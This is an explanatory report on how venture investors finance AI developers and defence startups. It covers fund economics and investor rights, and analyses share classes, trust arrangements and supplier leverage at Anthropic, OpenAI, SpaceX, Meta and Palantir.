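# Venture Investors, AI and Defence Technology: Influence, Ownership and the Risk of Concentrated Power

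## How venture investors came to finance AI and weapons

Venture investors are firms and people that buy stakes in young private companies, expecting a few very large successes to pay for many failures. In the United States, they have become an important source of money for the companies that develop the most capable AI models and for new weapons makers that compete with established military contractors. Some of these investors and company founders also fund election campaigns, advise government bodies or hold public office. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with stakes in several military ventures, chaired a Pentagon advisory board on innovation and then a national commission on AI (Schwarz, 2025, *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*).

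People who worry about venture investors' power over AI and defence make two claims. The weaker is that a few connected investors shape what AI and defence firms build and what rules those firms face. Supporting it requires examples of contracts, design decisions or clauses in bills that would have come out differently without an investor's effort or position. The stronger claim is that concentrated ownership of AI firms could give a few people power that courts, voters, rivals and staff can no longer stop or reverse. This requires much more proof, because shareholders may not control the company they own shares in, and the company may still be bound by the law. Nearly all the evidence on both claims is American and may not apply in countries where governments or banks finance such firms.

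### How a venture fund works

Most of the money a venture firm invests belongs to outside investors. A venture fund is a limited partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years with an optional extension of a year or two. The venture firm, as general partner, runs the fund and picks its investments. The limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families' investment offices and sovereign wealth funds, supply the capital and have no role in day-to-day decisions. This description and most of the figures below on how funds operate come from the *2026 Yearbook* (2026) of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body.

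A limited partner that commits $10 million pays it in instalments over the fund's first three to five years, as the general partner finds companies to invest in and calls for the money. A limited partner that misses a call can forfeit its existing interest in the fund. The general partner also charges a management fee, typically 2 per cent of the committed capital each year. On a $1 billion fund, that is $20 million a year, whether the investments do well or badly.

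Startups raise money in rounds. The seed round pays for a prototype or an early product, Series A follows once there is some sign of demand, and Series B, C and later rounds come after that. Rounds are usually 12 to 18 months apart, according to Schwarz. Each round sets a price. If a fund and a company agree that the company is worth $40 million and the fund then invests $10 million, the company is worth $50 million afterwards and the fund owns a fifth of it. New shares issued in later rounds reduce the percentage that existing shareholders own. In NVCA's illustration, a founder who starts with the whole company holds 70 per cent after the seed round, 50 per cent after Series A and 35 per cent after Series B.

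The fund gets cash only at an exit, when another company buys the startup, the startup lists on a stock exchange, or, increasingly, the fund sells its shares privately to another investor. Among US venture-backed companies that listed in 2025, the median time from first venture round to listing was a record 7.85 years, which is long for a fund with a ten-year life.

A fund distributes its proceeds in a fixed order. The limited partners first get back what they paid in, then receive a preferred return, typically 8 per cent a year. The general partner then takes its share of the gains, known as carried interest. This is typically 20 per cent, though Schwarz gives a range that runs up to 30. In NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, and the general partner receives about $40 million and the limited partners about $260 million. Since $40 million is a fifth of the entire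 $200 million profit, the general partner in this example must catch up to its full 20 per cent share after the limited partners have received their 8 per cent.

### Why a few deals carry the fund

A fund almost never triples its money by finding companies that each triple. Schwarz, citing Tegler (2023), gives the pattern as 6 per cent of deals producing 60 per cent of the returns. NVCA adds, from research on angel and early-stage portfolios, that about 34 per cent of investments end in total loss. Suppose that the $100 million fund buys 50 stakes of $2 million each, and leave fees aside. Both proportions then hold in a portfolio like this one:

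| Outcome | Companies | Cost | Proceeds | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 17 | $34m | $0 | 0 |
| Moderate success | 30 | $60m | $120m | 2 |
| Very large success | 3 | $6m | $180m | 30 |
| Whole fund | 50 | $100m | $300m | 3 |

The fund would still return $288 million without three of its moderate successes, but only $120 million on $100 million without its three big winners. At a preferred return of 8 per cent a year, investors would be owed more than $120 million in under two and a half years, so the general partner would probably earn no carried interest. With these odds, a manager does better to consider how large a company could become than how likely it is to fail.

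That favours large markets. If the fund's $2 million buys a fifth of a company and later rounds dilute the stake to a tenth, the company has to be worth $600 million for the stake to fetch $60 million. This rules out many sound businesses whose customers will never spend enough. Larger funds need larger exits. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture firm, now runs a fund of $8.5 billion. If the fund owned 5 per cent of its companies on average, they would have to be worth $340 billion together at exit for it to double its money. All exits by US venture-backed companies in 2025 totalled $217 billion.

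Venture firms also benefit from fast returns. A thirtyfold gain is roughly 97 per cent a year if it takes five years and 41 per cent a year if it takes ten, and the limited partners' 8 per cent keeps accruing while they wait. Schwarz, drawing on work by Kenney and Zysman, explains that every round at a higher price lets a venture firm mark up the holding in its books, which helps it raise a bigger fund and charge fees on that fund. A general partner can therefore profit from a rising valuation years before anyone knows whether the company can make money. These incentives make it rational to spend capital on gaining market share quickly, even at a loss.

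Weapons startups fit the venture model badly. According to the trade literature that Schwarz cites, a software startup may sell for a multiple of 10 or 15, while a defence startup usually sells for one or two, because a prime contractor's share price suffers if it pays a higher multiple than its own. (Prime contractors, or primes, are the few large firms, such as Lockheed Martin, that hold the main contracts for major weapons programmes.) To be worth backing, a defence startup therefore has to grow big enough to list on the stock market itself. Military customers also buy slowly. *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes the "valley of death" between a working product and bulk orders. It notes that even Shield AI, a highly valued drone maker, has military contracts but no programme of record, the Pentagon budget line that determines whether a defence business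 succeeds.

The arithmetic shows that investors have an incentive. Schwarz goes further and argues that they must remake the military market to suit their timetable, but only evidence about actual purchases can settle whether they do. The incentive also does not guarantee high returns. On NVCA's figures, the average venture fund has roughly matched public stock indices, and a minority of top funds accounts for whatever premium the industry earns. Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, told Garfinkle that investors in every new sector expect dozens of winners and that nothing in the record supports that expectation.

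### What an investor can do inside a company

Investors in a startup usually receive preferred stock, a class of share with contractual rights that the founders' and employees' common stock lacks. Some of these rights are financial, such as a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Others affect investors' influence over the company.

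- A board seat. The lead investor in a round, who negotiates the price, typically takes one. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions.
- A board observer. An observer attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote.
- Vetoes over major decisions, which lawyers call protective provisions. New fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter are the usual subjects.
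- Information rights, which oblige the company to send the investor accounts and forecasts. Private companies publish little, so this is worth more than it sounds.
- The choice to fund or refuse the next round. Most venture firms hold money back for this purpose.

These tools give investors different kinds of power. A veto lets an investor block a merger but not bring one about, and a single director can argue but may be outvoted. Refusing to fund the next round is not a contractual right, yet it may be the strongest way to influence a company that is short of cash, because outsiders tend to read an existing investor's refusal as a warning. It has hardly any effect on a company with many willing backers. Investors also have limited time for each company, and management runs it day to day. NVCA cites research by Gorman and Sahlman in which lead investors spent about 80 hours a year, or two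 working weeks, on site with each company whose board they sat on.

For years, venture investors typically took a big stake in a company, joined its board and gave it advice. When Facebook listed in 2012, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4 per cent of it, and three venture investors (Jim Breyer of Accel, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel) sat on its board. Benchmark owned 11 per cent of Uber at its listing and also had a partner on the board. *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, contrasts this with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Spark Capital led a funding round at Anthropic in 2023 and one of its investors, Yasmin Razavi, joined the board, but Anthropic now has roughly 300 investors, some of which only bought shares second-hand. Knowing that a firm has invested in Anthropic therefore tells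 us very little about what it can decide, since the investors in a company don't necessarily hold the votes.

### From military money to consumer software and back

Venture capital has had ties to military technology since the 1940s, when some of the first venture investments went to inventions meant to help soldiers in battle. In the 1950s, technology firms began to cluster around Palo Alto, where they were supported by universities and military spending. Until the 1990s, the largest employer in Silicon Valley was Lockheed Missiles and Space, now part of Lockheed Martin. The internet also began as a Pentagon project, ARPANET.

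In the 1990s and early 2000s, investors turned to civilian products. According to Schwarz, they did so because a handful of prime contractors controlled the defence market and its buying procedures, commercial software paid far better, and many investors thought weapons too risky for their reputations. Consumer internet companies also became cheap to start. NVCA dates this change to 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing capacity that would previously have cost a young company millions to build.

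Venture investors began returning to defence in the mid-2010s. They had large gains to reinvest, and armed forces were using more of the kinds of software that civilians also bought. In 2015 the defence secretary Ash Carter set up an office, now the Defense Innovation Unit, to fund small military startups. Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded, was an early example for investors of a startup that could succeed with government customers. In 2017 Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril with several others, including Stephens, to make drones, surveillance systems and the software that links them.

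Many people in the industry still objected. Google's employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse in 2019. *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, attributes the later change of mood to patriotism, fear of losing to rival powers, the war in Ukraine and the prospect of big contracts. It adds that companies have cracked down on staff who speak out. The war gave investors proof from a battlefield, but it cannot have started their return to defence, which was under way by 2017. An investor whom Garfinkle quotes explains it more simply, saying that Palantir and Anduril had made money, so other profitable defence companies looked possible.

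How sharply venture investors turned towards defence depends on what counts as defence. Garfinkle writes that venture firms rarely invested in the sector in 2018, but Fortune's *Why VCs are betting on defense tech* (2023) gives a PitchBook total of $135.3 billion across 4,744 deals from 2016 to 2022. That total includes satellites, cybersecurity and communications, which investors had always been willing to fund, whereas their willingness to fund weapons was new.

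### The main investors and firms

Seven venture firms recur in the rest of this report. The table gives examples of their holdings, based on investor lists from Schwarz, the Philadelphia Inquirer, Washington Technology's *Andreesen Horowitz, Hadrian and Valinor detail their newest capital raises*, and an article on Anduril's finances from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *美軍事科技新創安杜里爾估值飆升 潛力 IPO 引市場矚目* (2026). Fundable's *Top Defense Tech Deals*, a commercial deal list, is a source only for 8VC. Saronic builds uncrewed ships, and Hadrian runs automated factories for defence manufacturers.

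| Venture firm | Who is behind it | Some holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz ("a16z") | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anduril, Shield AI, SpaceX, Saronic, Hadrian |
| Founders Fund | Peter Thiel; Trae Stephens is a partner | Anduril, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hadrian |
| Sequoia Capital | One of Silicon Valley's best-known partnerships | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Thrive Capital | Joshua Kushner | OpenAI, Anduril |
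| General Catalyst | A large partnership active at every stage | Anduril |
| Lux Capital | A partnership that specialises in science and engineering | Anduril, Hadrian |
| 8VC | Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir | Saronic |

They are far from the only backers of military technology. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) reports how many of the top 100 national-security startups in one ranking each investor has backed. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor funded by US intelligence agencies, leads with 33. Andreessen Horowitz has backed 15 and Lockheed Martin's venture arm 14. These counts show how widely each investor has invested, but not the size of its stakes.

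On the AI side, the largest firms are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic. By September 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230 investors, and Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion. Facebook, by comparison, raised $2.4 billion before going public. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI developer, xAI, for $250 billion, so one company now builds rockets, satellites and frontier AI models. SpaceX went public that June at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion.

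Palantir has traded on the stock market since 2020, and Shield AI was worth $12.7 billion at its last reported valuation. Anduril, the biggest private weapons startup, was valued at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion in May 2026. In July, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported that the company was discussing a further round. In October, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reported that the valuation was based on an offer to buy $1.3 billion of employees' shares. That valuation is about 41 times Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion, and 商傳媒 expects the company to make an operating loss of about $1.2 billion in 2026. Lockheed Martin, by comparison, had $75 billion in revenue and $5 billion in profit.

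### How much money there is

US startups took in $320 billion of venture investment in 2025, and 30 per cent of it went to ten companies. In the first nine months of 2026 the total reached $515.8 billion, and AI companies received 82.7 per cent of it, according to NVCA. OpenAI's $122 billion round alone made up more than two-fifths of all US venture investment in the first quarter of 2026, based on figures in PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026).

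There is no agreed total for investment in defence startups. Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) gives two figures for that year, $49.1 billion from PitchBook and $17.9 billion from another data company, CB Insights. Both include firms with mainly civilian markets, but they define the sector differently. PitchBook's definition is so broad that Nvidia's purchase of Groq, a maker of AI chips, tops its list of defence exits. The growth is clearer than the amount, since PitchBook's figure rose by four-fifths in a year and CB Insights' more than doubled.

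The amount venture funds raise from limited partners differs from the amount startups receive, though the two are easily confused. Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 figures are for fundraising. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) announced that the firm had raised over $15 billion: $6.75 billion for later-stage "growth" companies, $1.7 billion each for software applications and infrastructure, $700 million for biology and health, about $1.2 billion for American Dynamism (the firm's name for companies that serve or depend on the government, including defence companies) and $3 billion for other strategies. Horowitz called this "over 18% of all venture capital dollars allocated in the United States in 2025".

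The post gives no calculation, but its figure can be reconstructed. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports that US venture funds raised $66.1 billion in 2025. Fifteen billion is 22.7 per cent of that, or 18.5 per cent if the $15 billion is first added to the total, which fits the post's claim. The claim therefore seems to concern money that limited partners committed to funds, and it mixes two years, since PitchBook-NVCA count the raise in 2026. Startups received $320 billion in 2025, and $15 billion is under 5 per cent of that. Fundraising is still concentrated. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive together raised 52.8 per cent of all the money raised by US venture funds in that quarter.

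The firm has raised more since. In August, George and Raghuram (2026) announced an expansion of the growth fund in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*. *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026) puts the increase at $1.75 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*, describes a separate $1.1 billion fund for chips, robots and other AI hardware that came days earlier. Horowitz is open about wanting more than returns, and the January post treats pushing "the policies of the country in the right direction" as part of the job.

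Even so, $15 billion is about an eighth of what OpenAI raised in one round, and at that scale venture firms are minor contributors. Investors outside the venture industry, such as sovereign wealth funds, hedge funds and large companies, took part in deals that made up 83 per cent of US venture investment by value in 2025. Some of the biggest shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic are now technology companies that also sell them chips or computing. Weapons startups need less money, and venture firms still set the terms of their funding. Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz, for example, led the $5 billion round that doubled Anduril's valuation in May. Based on money alone, a venture investor should have far more influence at Anduril than at OpenAI.

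## Owning shares, holding votes and controlling a company

Money is only a rough guide to power inside a company, because founders can sell most of the shares and keep most of the votes. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of it and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither could vote on ordinary matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders had a smaller combined stake than Amazon and a majority of the votes. A trust with no claim on the company's profits had the right to choose most of the directors. People use the word "ownership" for all of these positions, although it runs together four different things:

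- Economic rights are a shareholder's claim on the company's profits and value.
- Voting rights are a shareholder's say in electing directors and approving major decisions, such as a merger.
- A company's charter can reserve the choice of certain directors for one class of shareholder, or for an outside body, whatever the other shareholders want.
- Contracts can give leverage to people who own nothing. A company that relies on one supplier for chips or computing power has good reason to listen to it.

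Control is the ability to determine what a company does. It can come from votes, board seats, contracts or the position of chief executive, but not from economic rights alone.

Even in a company with a single class of share, where votes are proportional to money invested, shareholders do not get board seats in proportion to their votes. If they fill each seat by a simple vote, somebody with 51 per cent can choose the whole board and somebody with 49 per cent may choose nobody. The few percentage points that take a shareholder past half the votes therefore add far more control than the rest, and founders who want to keep control design share classes that keep them above half.

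### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering raised about $81 billion before the banks took up their option on extra shares, and that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of common stock.

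| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote together |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
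| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot vote its stake, but it can sell it to a buyer who could. Such a sale would not threaten the founders' control, because Class A holders share the same 49.9 per cent however many there are. Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

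Anthropic's seven founders together own an estimated tenth or so of the company, depending on which shares are counted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports from the filing that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion in total. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*, gives Amazon's 14.6 per cent stake as 1.94 billion shares. That implies about 13.3 billion shares outstanding, of which the founders own roughly 13 per cent. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes employees' options, unconverted notes and other stock that Anthropic has yet to issue. On that count the founders own about 9 per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put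 the stake of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about 2 per cent, which is consistent with these estimates.

The founders have more than 50.1 per cent of the votes because they can also vote their Class A shares. If we exclude the non-voting stock of Amazon, Google and the other suppliers, at most about 9.4 billion Class A shares remain. The founders hold about 18 per cent of those, which adds 9 percentage points to their share of the vote. If they all agree, they cast about 59 per cent of the general vote with 13 per cent of the outstanding shares.

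### Why one share and not ten votes each

The more familiar way for founders to keep control is the supervoting share, which carries more votes than other shares of the same economic value. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, each of Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares has ten votes, while an ordinary share has one. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of the shares, with ten votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founder's fraction of the votes is 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*). The founder therefore has a majority of the votes when *f* is more than one-eleventh, or about 9 per cent.

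Supervoting shares usually lose their extra votes when the founder sells them or gives them away. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, so with ten votes a share, their combined portion of the general vote would have fallen from about 69 per cent to about 27 per cent. The single Class F share avoids this problem because it carries a fixed 50.1 per cent of the vote, which issuing new stock does not dilute. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. If all seven founders did so, they would together own about a quarter of 1 per cent of the company and keep their majority.

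The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) traces the design to Palantir, whose founders also hold a fixed proportion of the votes. A donor can also give away shares without the votes attached to them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, published with Anthropic's filing, under which Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

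Unequal voting rights have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Across all industries the proportion was 41 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes lagged by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control makes companies better, because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping the votes, and investors who want the shares accept it.

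### Deadlock and expiry

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, Founder LLC. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member. The members decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Four founders own about 7 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares.

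If a majority of Founder LLC's members cannot agree, its votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders decide the matter. Public investors can have a decisive say only in this way while the Class F share exists. This should rarely happen, because seven members voting yes or no always produce a majority if nobody abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely once a founder has left and six members remain, or if the members split among several candidates for a board seat.

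The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it expires once fewer than three of the seven have been members of Founder LLC for 90 days. As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority, so with three remaining, two people could cast 50.1 per cent of the vote.

Anthropic's shareholders would not gain control of the company upon expiry. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up each year. This arrangement, which most large American companies have abandoned, makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the board. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

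### The trust and how others can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Because the founders have a majority of the general vote, they and the trustees choose the entire board. The trust has places for five trustees but had only four when the company listed: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

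The trustees' power to choose most of the directors is large, since the board can dismiss the chief executive, but it is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the board supervises the executives, who decide with their staff how to build and sell Claude. Under the terms described in the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic has described the trust's purpose as preparing for extreme events. For example, the trustees might ensure that executives have reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks even if a rival could then release first. It is unclear who would make the final decision to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer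 to the board.

The trust can also lose its board majority by neglecting to fill a seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's charter before the listing and reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in October. That left three directors for the trust and three for the shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee.

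Other groups have always had some way to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers. The new structure gives employees a role in this. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees act through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

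The employees are thus a check on the founders in a dispute with the trust, since the founders need their support, but how strong a check depends on whether they would ever withhold it. Their managers are on one side of the dispute, and many employees own shares whose value may depend on the outcome. In the nearest precedent, employees sided with the chief executive against the board. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody disputed its right to do so. Within four days, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

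That board had control by every formal test, but it could not enforce its decision. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about bodies that protect a company's mission and can override its investors. They count only three companies with such a body: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the power to choose directors gives little control if the staff and financiers will leave with the chief executive.

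### OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta and Palantir compared

OpenAI has since reorganised, turning its business in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. The foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares, but under a memorandum with California's attorney general, which Stokel-Walker describes, it can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. Microsoft held about 27 per cent after the reorganisation but has no comparable right to choose the board. OpenAI has since issued many new shares, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now.

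The table's figures for SpaceX, Meta and Palantir come from the companies' regulatory filings. The SpaceX figures predate its merger with xAI and its listing.

| Company | Economic share | Vote share | Who picks the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders about 13%; Amazon 14.6%; Google 13.4% | Founders 50.1% through Class F, about 59% in all; Amazon and Google none | Trust picks four of seven; founders' votes decide the other three |
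| OpenAI | Foundation 26%; Microsoft about 27% in October 2025; staff and other investors the rest | Special rights for the foundation decide the election of directors | The foundation |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk about 42% before the merger | Musk about 79% before the merger | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg about 13% in 2025 | Zuckerberg about 61% in 2025 | Zuckerberg |
| Palantir | Three founders, who must keep at least 100 million shares, or about 4% | Just under 50% | In practice, the founders |

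Musk's current percentages will be different, but he almost certainly still has a majority of the votes. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts SpaceX's June listing at $75 billion. That is about 4 per cent of the company's value, far too little to outweigh a 79 per cent vote. Because Musk controls SpaceX, he also controls xAI.

Palantir's three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, hold special shares whose number of votes adjusts to give them together just under half of the total. Because some shareholders never vote, this is nearly always enough to decide a vote. They hold this power because they founded the company. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has no equivalent right, so counting only the fund's holdings would miss most of his influence at Palantir.

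Outside investors do not hold a majority of the votes in any of the five companies. The important difference is how many people have to agree. Zuckerberg and Musk can each win a shareholder vote alone. At Anthropic, four founders have to agree, and even then they cannot replace the trust's directors. The OpenAI Foundation acts through its board, and many of that board's members also sit on the board of the company the foundation supervises. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has appointed a few people who do not sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings without a vote.

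### Suppliers as shareholders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are strategic investors, meaning companies that own part of an AI firm and also sell to it, buy from it or compete with it. They may have little need for votes if their contracts already give them what they want.

In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had ordered the companies to provide information about the deals. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be the exclusive supplier. The AI firms had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, so a good part of an investment could return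 to the cloud company as sales.

The FTC's staff identified three risks. The partnerships could make chips and skilled engineers harder for other AI firms to obtain. They could make it expensive for the AI firm in the partnership to change supplier. They could also give a cloud company access to confidential technical and business information about a firm it competes with. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Anthropic's 2026 filings make it possible to check how these risks have developed at one company, and the amounts involved are now much larger.

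Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. The Google minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, which is close to Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone, put at $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz.

Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on what it buys or how fast it grows. AMD, a chip designer, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo, and part of Amazon's money depends on how much computing capacity comes into service. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

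Broadcom's arrangement is the most complex, because it is Anthropic's supplier, lender and shareholder. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly rent by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes normally bear interest of 9 per cent a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. The rate is 13 per cent for notes issued during what the contract defines as a breach period. At the normal rate, $1 billion of postponed rent grows to about $1.31 billion in three years. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing.

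Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for distribution. Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud accounts they already have with these companies, which keep a fee. These sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the arrangement lets the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms, and that they might put their own need for computing power, or that of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry as the commission's chair, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

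### Whether a supplier without votes can steer a company

The best evidence that an investor can influence a company without a board vote comes from OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and for most of that year it kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity. It gave up that right in the October reorganisation, and within a week OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. The speed suggests that Microsoft's terms had been keeping OpenAI from buying elsewhere. If so, Microsoft had influence in the strict sense, because OpenAI would have made a different decision without those terms, and Microsoft did not need a vote on OpenAI's board to have it.

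The events of November 2023 support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, but it had enough computing power and money to offer jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, which made the employees' threat to resign credible. Perhaps they would have forced his return anyway, since nearly all of them had signed a letter demanding it, but Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier for them.

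There is no such evidence at Anthropic. Zinner lists the suppliers' contractual rights but cautions that their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company. Suppliers might also have reasons to hold back. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so damaging Anthropic would damage Amazon's own investment. Google expects more than $120 billion from its cloud contract with Anthropic, and harming the company could put that revenue at risk. Anthropic buys computing power from both of them and from others, so no single supplier can shut it down.

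The listing weakened the leverage that Google and AMD had over Anthropic through conditional financing. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of stock halved its remaining conditional financing, from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD likewise paid $2.5 billion at once instead of as Anthropic met the delivery targets. Zinner calculates that the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash. A threat to withhold the remaining Google financing would put little pressure on Anthropic, which kept about $117 billion from the listing.

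Having cash does not guarantee access to chips, however. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. A company that lost one of its main suppliers could not quickly find that much capacity elsewhere, and some contracts make such a loss possible. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, whose xAI is a direct rival, under an agreement that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX therefore has little to do with who owns Anthropic's shares.

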